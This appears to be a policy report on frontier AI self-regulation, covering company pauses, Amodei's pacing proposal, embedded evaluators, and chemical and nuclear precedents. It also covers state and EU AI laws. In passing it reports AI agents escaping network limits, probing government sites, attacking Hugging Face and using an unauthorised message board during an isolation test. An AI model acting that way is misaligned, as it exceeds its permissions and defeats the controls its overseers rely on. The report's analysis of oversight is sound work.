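| OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape from network limits, or probes of government sites | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
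| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions | Newer GPT-6.2 models were out by 19 November | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, from November to January | OpenAI and Google brought out new models in November |

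Among these decisions, OpenAI's looks like the biggest sacrifice, because it shelved a nearly finished product while Anthropic and Google were presenting theirs. But the delay was short, as its customers had GPT-6.2 within about seven weeks of the start of October.

Most of these cases are weak evidence of whether companies can keep up restraint that sets them back. A company whose agents are escaping risks lawsuits and damage to its systems, so it would probably want to stop and fix the problem even if it had no competitors. Anthropic's delay to pre-training is better evidence. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was a proactive choice. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in about 11. The delay will lose less progress than that, since other work continues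 in the meantime.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a new model and using it for capabilities research on the next one. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

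### Who wants to slow down?

Amodei set out his case on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now he argued that an extra year or two would be very useful.

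He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

In the sequel, posted on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. METR's study of the company took 11 weeks, so a similar evaluation would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, mainly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

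Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the September essay and promised to match its first step. OpenAI later published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved during pre-training. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it proposed that other companies do the same so that everyone could track the pace. Such figures could help outsiders check compliance with a speed limit. Competitors would also learn who is ahead, and such knowledge increases danger in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

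The Indian Express lists Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the supporters of a slowdown, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among its opponents. Microsoft's leaders fall in between. Satya Nadella supports pacing but does not want a few firms controlling it, while Suleyman has focused on disclosure to outside parties. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay, which implies that companies can make such decisions separately. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, so Amodei's second step lacked the government support it needs.

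Critics disagree about what is wrong with Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A general slowdown would help the leader stay ahead, so Karpf's suspicion is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the limits. It is a weaker objection to the sequel, which would let regulators block Anthropic's models too. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

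### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. In the game, this is a way to notice a breach sooner.

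Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has much less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

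Anthropic's other partner is the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. Anthropic's criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include independence from Anthropic and rule out evaluators who hold its shares.

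On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman had promised. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, but must involve the company before any substantive conversation with employees not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

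Transluce has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks from early December to examine a few models and some of OpenAI's tests. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

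Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve individual assessors and choose whom they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's terms support part of the complaint. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is fairer. It concludes that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work but has not yet kept Altman's promise.

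METR's reports on Anthropic, which began before the embedded programme, show the value and limits of access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without access could hardly have reached that conclusion.

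METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. If companies released new models every two months, a breach could go unnoticed for almost two rounds, and a two-round delay raises the required weight to about 0.58. Embedded staff might report a breach sooner, if they can do so before finishing a long study.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide technical methods, but it would be a bad reason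 to hide whether Anthropic had observed its 14-day wait, since a yes or no would not help competitors with their research.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing on a slowdown, even if they trust each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers would have less to choose from, much as if three manufacturers had agreed to cut production. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

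Safety is a weak defence in such a case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law treats competition as beneficial and leaves exceptions to Congress. The courts have some reason to be strict. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without a trial. A pact between AI companies could likewise protect their profits or delay a safer product.

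Several forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. A company can pause on its own, and a competitor can follow, as long as the two have not agreed to it. Companies can share warnings about security flaws or develop common safety tests, provided they do not use these to control prices or output. They can also jointly ask Congress to limit the speed of AI development, and obeying such a law would not be a private agreement. Informal approval from the White House would give much less protection, because state governments and private parties can also bring antitrust cases.

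A conditional promise such as "We will delay our model if our competitors delay theirs" is close to the strategy that sustains restraint in the repeated game, but it could be seen as a public invitation to collude, which the Federal Trade Commission has treated as unfair competition. An unconditional delay like Anthropic's is safer legally, though it gives competitors no reason to wait.

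## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Self-regulation appears to have worked in the American nuclear power industry after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In the American chemical industry, it failed to cut pollution after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, although it may have prevented accidents. Nuclear operators accepted intrusive inspections, risked losing their insurance if they left the scheme, and knew that a federal regulator could shut their plants, while chemical companies graded themselves. AI companies have begun to let inspectors in, but they don't face most of the other pressures that nuclear operators did, and they compete much harder than nuclear operators.

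### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Canadian companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. In 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required all its members to adopt it.

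The American version had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes did not require specific results. A company that had to make an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" could comply by redesigning its production or just by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

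King and Lenox tested the programme with federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's weighted total with the total expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so someone looking only at members' progress might have called the programme a success. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. This test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could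 easily miss an effect. Still, neither test showed any benefit from membership.

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems join to get help, members will look bad even if the programme works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

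Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled more than three and a half years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, with fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in several others. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

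The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates are from the years before outside certification.

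A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while a slow release of chemicals mostly harms other people, few of whom notice. Members had selfish reasons to follow the safety codes but not the pollution codes. Market pressure on AI companies is similarly uneven.

### What outside certification changed

From 2005, the association required certification by outside auditors. Andrew King, by then at Dartmouth, wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme.

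Third-party certification does not seem to have cut pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after certification was introduced and found no discernible effect on members' emissions relative to those of other plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

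A draft of the emissions study by Vidovic and colleagues suggests why. Auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with easy goals could pass. The programme also had less left to achieve, because government rules covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

Responsible Care still follows this model. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell whether the audits or the programme caused the fall.

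### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest public description of INPO's methods in 2011, when it considered INPO as a model for oil companies. At that time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

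An INPO inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for one visit. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks observing work on site, including how staff handle simulated emergencies. They then take a week or two to review their findings. INPO discourages checklists because staff can tick every box without running a plant well.

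The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO names only the plants that got a 1.

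INPO's grades also affect what operators pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers damage to plants and the cost of decontamination, and it charges less for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to arrange equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover, and none had ever left.

INPO keeps its reports from the public but tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems. From 1984, inspectors reported unsafe conditions at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the utility's response and kept pressing. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, an INPO panel condemned the utility's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

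### Why operators accepted it, and whether it worked

The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed well over 100 people for his account of INPO. His title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the operators' situation after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when another accident at any plant could have ended the business for all of them. Before then, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", a phrase from Rees that the oil spill commission quotes. The industry's unity therefore resulted largely from the accident.

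Inspections also saved operators money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In 1998, MIT researchers modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to less than $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. It now has a staff of 300, with about 60 more on loan, according to Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*.

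The oil spill commission reports that the nuclear industry has had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in its collective radiation accident rate since the 1980s. But it says only that INPO "does appear" to have helped. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every utility joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened its own oversight over the same years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes much of the industry's safety culture to protest movements and the public scrutiny that followed the accident.

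The absence of another major accident is weaker evidence for INPO than it sounds. About 100 reactors running for 40 years gives 4,000 reactor-years, and even if the true risk were one serious accident in that time, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too leniently and depending on industry funding. The case for INPO therefore rests mostly on detailed accounts of how it changed operators' behaviour. The statistical evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is much stronger.

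### The conditions, applied to AI

King and Lenox compared their findings with Rees's and suggested that self-regulation needs penalties backed by well-informed outsiders. The table lists the other main differences between the two schemes.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None required | Every site, every two years | Begun at Anthropic and OpenAI, with unequal access |
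| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, reports to the regulator | None specified in the joint pledges |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Partial |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Enforced the law but not the codes | Could shut a plant | No US agency has to approve a frontier model |
| Competition over the thing restrained | Cutting pollution could raise costs | Little competition for customers | Intense competition over capability and speed |

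METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is the closest AI equivalent to an inspection by INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. The auditors required by the White House accord may turn out to be more like the chemical industry's certifiers, who checked management systems rather than results. INPO keeps its findings from the public, but it shares every grade with competitors' chief executives and tells the regulator about serious problems. The accord doesn't guarantee that competitors or a regulator will learn what its auditors find.

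AI has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer, but the large cloud hosts could take on part of its role in imposing penalties. If Microsoft, Google and Amazon each required developers to pass an outside inspection before selling models through their clouds, leaving the scheme would become expensive. However, antitrust law might force each host to decide alone, and developers could then favour the most lenient one. Responsible Care, which asked chemical companies to audit their suppliers' environmental performance, is a precedent for pressure from customers such as Sony.

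A shared reputation isn't enough to make self-regulation work. It gave chemical companies a reason to join the industry's Responsible Care program, but membership also made careless companies harder to tell from careful ones. The accident at Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than 30 years, whereas investors kept backing AI companies after the break-ins of 2026. The pressure to protect a shared reputation is probably weakest on diversified groups. King and Lenox found that companies focused on chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care, and a scandal about AI would threaten a smaller part of Microsoft's or Sony's business than of OpenAI's.

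A regulator, the NRC, backs the nuclear scheme. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Coal ash suggests how much that backing matters. Electric utilities, which also ran the nuclear scheme, opposed regulation of the toxic ash from power stations and offered a voluntary plan, and the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The nuclear scheme could lose some of its backing too. Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture so strong. AI companies that behave well could likewise persuade governments that oversight is unnecessary.

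**Competition.** In 1979 most American utilities had captive customers and regulated prices. If one shut a reactor for repairs, its neighbours did not take its customers, so they could lend it engineers without helping a rival. When OpenAI delays a model, its customers can switch to Claude the same day. New nuclear companies face competition more like OpenAI's, and many are hesitating to join INPO. Of nine start-ups in a federal reactor programme, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, which has support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, said it hoped to join.

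### Do these comparisons mislead?

The oil spill commission was cautious about applying the nuclear model even to oil drilling. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while drilling companies keep changing locations and technology. Drilling companies also worried about revealing trade secrets to competitors and about antitrust claims. All of these objections are stronger for AI. Developers release new models every few months, so an inspection every two years would miss several generations. An engineer from Google would be a well-informed inspector at OpenAI, but might also learn how to build a better model.

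Inspectors also need to know how to recognize danger. Nuclear engineers could measure radiation and understood how a reactor core could melt down long before Three Mile Island, but AI evaluators still disagree about how to test whether a model would resist human control. An AI equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) might therefore give companies precise grades based on the wrong measures.

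Comparisons with banking have a similar weakness. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but the supervisors have legal powers that the evaluators lack. The oil spill commission describes a voluntary programme, begun by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to mortgages.

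The two main cases differ on at least four of the five conditions, so comparing them cannot show which condition matters most or whether a scheme could succeed without one of them. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI companies must fail because they compete, or that they would succeed if they hired enough inspectors.

The comparisons are more useful for deciding what to ask of self-regulation. Chemical companies seem to have prevented accidents that would have hurt them, and nuclear operators welcomed inspections that kept their plants running. AI companies have similar reasons to cooperate on keeping agents within their permissions, protecting model weights and reporting break-ins, since failures in these areas lose them customers and money. Neither industry offers an example of companies voluntarily holding back their best product for long while their competitors sold theirs.

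## How do promises become law, and what do companies lobby for?

AI companies' promises have become law mainly because legislators borrowed them. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish them, and New York will do the same from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. The EU has a similar rule. California and New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but they let the company decide how strict that framework is. Leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now say they want regulation. Companies have also pressed for lighter rules or for a federal law to replace state laws. Lobbying records seldom show who asked for which change.

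### Four sets of rules

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for the most capable, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California |
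| Main duties | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; for the most capable models, also reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement every two years | As in New York, but file the statement every year and hire an independent auditor |
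| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for the statement; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |

The maximum penalty is far larger in Europe than in California. For a company with annual sales of $300 billion, which is less than Microsoft's, the European maximum would be $9 billion. California's maximum is $1 million, about what Microsoft earned from OpenAI every 13 minutes in the quarter to September 2026. The Californian act does not explain how to count violations, so a company that broke a rule for several models might owe several million dollars, but even that would be a minor expense. The state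 laws therefore rely more on publicity and employees who report wrongdoing than on fines.

The three states define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 probably falls well short of the threshold. The general-purpose frontier model that Microsoft is preparing might exceed it, and the laws would then apply from the start of its training. Sony is not known to have trained a model near the threshold. None of the three laws puts duties on a company that only uses other developers' models.

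### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it leaves out most of the detail. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) supplies that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted the code, and signing is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the act by following the code. A company that refuses must still comply, but has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

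Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The difference doesn't prove that any company left, because the Commission names only companies that agree to be listed and adds some names late. Meta, DeepSeek, Samsung and Sony were not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI therefore has to prove in some other way that it respects copyright. The copyright provisions are the part of the code that matters most to a music owner such as Sony.

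The safety chapter comes closer to the Seoul pause clause than any of the state laws do. A signatory has to write a framework, set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if it judges that the risk meets them. The company still writes the criteria, but it has to send the framework to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions and seek changes. The office is backed by a law that carries large fines. Mistral signed the code, so it may now have to write the full framework it promised in Seoul, though the public might see only a summary.

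### What the state laws require

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025, and it took effect the following January, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The act's text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any severe risks they have found in using their own models internally. The summaries are confidential, but they give state officials some information about unreleased models that outsiders checking the Seoul pledge did not have.

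The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, with death or injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of event;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
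- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. The fourth category might apply, because the agents used an unauthorised message board during a test that was meant to isolate them. But OpenAI could argue that they were trying to learn how the scoring worked, not using deception against its controls. If a lawyer can reasonably advise a company not to report the best-known AI security incident of 2026, the definition is too narrow.

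Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and that the agreed text was weaker than the one legislators had passed that summer. The legislature then wrote the agreed changes into an amendment, which Hochul signed in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's law closely, but it creates an office in the state's financial regulator with the power to write further rules. That office could strengthen the disclosure rules without a new vote in the legislature, for example by requiring developers to submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident.

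Illinois went furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it.

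The Illinois requirement is stricter than the White House accord, which requires an auditor but not publication. However, the Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer whose framework sets very loose thresholds could pass. Certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness.

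### One duty, from pledge to statute

A few companies voluntarily wrote safety frameworks before the Seoul pledge committed its signatories to writing them, and 12 of the 20 signatories had one by December 2025.

Californian legislators used both the successes and the failures of the pledge as reasons for a law. In their findings, they wrote that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same sentence. Legislators could base the duty on a pledge that had already been tested, and companies could hardly call it unworkable when their competitors were already doing it.

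Most of the Seoul text became law. Developers in all three states must explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, protect model weights and use outside testers. The laws leave out the promise to stop. A framework must describe how the company considers safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but it does not have to include any condition for halting.

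If a company includes such a condition anyway, California can enforce it, because a large developer may be fined for failing to "comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose one developer promises to pause whenever a model gives a beginner meaningful help with a pathogen, and another promises to "take appropriate action". Both then release a model that gives such help. Although the first developer made the better promise, California has a clear case against it and a weak one against the second.

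Companies therefore have an incentive to write vaguer frameworks. They can also change a strict rule before they break it, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect. It cited competition as its reason, and there is no evidence that the law played a part. Legislators could remove this incentive by setting a minimum standard for thresholds, so that a vague framework would itself be a violation.

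### The effect inside Microsoft

The change log at the end of Microsoft's February 2026 framework lists the EU code, the RAISE Act and California's act as the reasons for the revision. Illinois had not yet passed its law. The log is unusually direct evidence that outside rules change a company's own rules.

| Change in Microsoft's framework | Microsoft's explanation | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
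| Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation | Follows the new code and laws | The EU code, which names both risks |
| Review at least every 12 months instead of every six | To align with "regulatory obligations" | The state laws' yearly review |
| Screens models covered by frontier laws | To align its scope with regulation | All three |
| Repeats the deeper assessment after material changes, no longer every six months | To align with "emerging industry standards" | Other companies' practice |

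The new rules seem to have led Microsoft to broaden its framework but conduct reviews less often, even though the law allowed it to keep the six-month interval. A legal minimum can raise standards at companies that were doing less, but it can also give companies that were doing more an excuse to cut back.

Microsoft says it made the last change in the table to follow other companies, which had moved towards less frequent assessments, and not to meet a legal duty. Because California's act refers to industry practice, a looser practice that spreads among companies could gain some legal standing too.

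### When a false promise breaks the law

A public promise can create legal risk even where no AI law applies, because US consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally has to show that a claim would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

A false claim that outside experts test every model could meet this standard, because a bank choosing a supplier might rely on it. Promises are harder to judge. A promise is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, but a company that later changes its mind and says so publicly has usually not deceived anyone.

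Investors can similarly sue under securities law over a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, but they have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Microsoft has long faced this risk. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave it many more shareholders who could sue.

California's act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. To enforce this, the attorney general does not need to find a misled customer or an investor who lost money. A company can still defend itself by showing that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

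The FTC has been looking at OpenAI's statements for years. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes an early FTC demand for the company's advertisements, its public statements about what its products can do, and its disclosures about their risks. Claims Journal (2025) reported in September that an investigation of ChatGPT under consumer protection law had been open since 2023. The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a market study, then use that information to open a formal investigation.

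On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. A probe is not a finding that any company broke the law. The earlier investigation of OpenAI was still open after about two years, so this one may also take a long time.

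### What Microsoft has asked for

Microsoft made its boldest public proposal in May 2023, when it suggested in a paper called *Governing AI* that governments license the developers of highly capable models and the operators of the data centres that run them. Its president, Brad Smith, supported licensing again before a US Senate subcommittee that September. No state has adopted it. New York and Illinois come closest, because they bar large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and developers don't need either state to approve the model.

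The argument then moved to pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. That month Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, criticised the proposed ban and argued that rules could help the field to advance. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Horvitz did not speak for the whole company, so his remarks do not cancel out the reported lobbying, but they suggest that senior people at Microsoft disagreed about the ban.

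In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law or a court would have to strike it down. Illinois passed its law seven months after the order.

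Microsoft's position on the individual state bills is less clear. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters of the state's bill and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, among its opponents. A trade group's letter should not count as the view of each member, because the group may express the position of its most worried members, and a company can let the group oppose a bill while staying silent itself.

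Microsoft's federal filings show that it spent around $10 million a year on lobbying in 2023 and 2024. That total covers every subject, including taxes and government contracts. US filings list the bills that lobbyists worked on, so they can show that Microsoft had an interest in an AI bill, but not how much it spent on that bill or whether it was for or against it.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

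Anthropic has the most consistent public record of asking for rules. It supported California's bill, and in November 2026 Amodei asked for a law requiring a waiting period before a much more capable model helps build its successor. However, a general slowdown could also help Anthropic keep its position.

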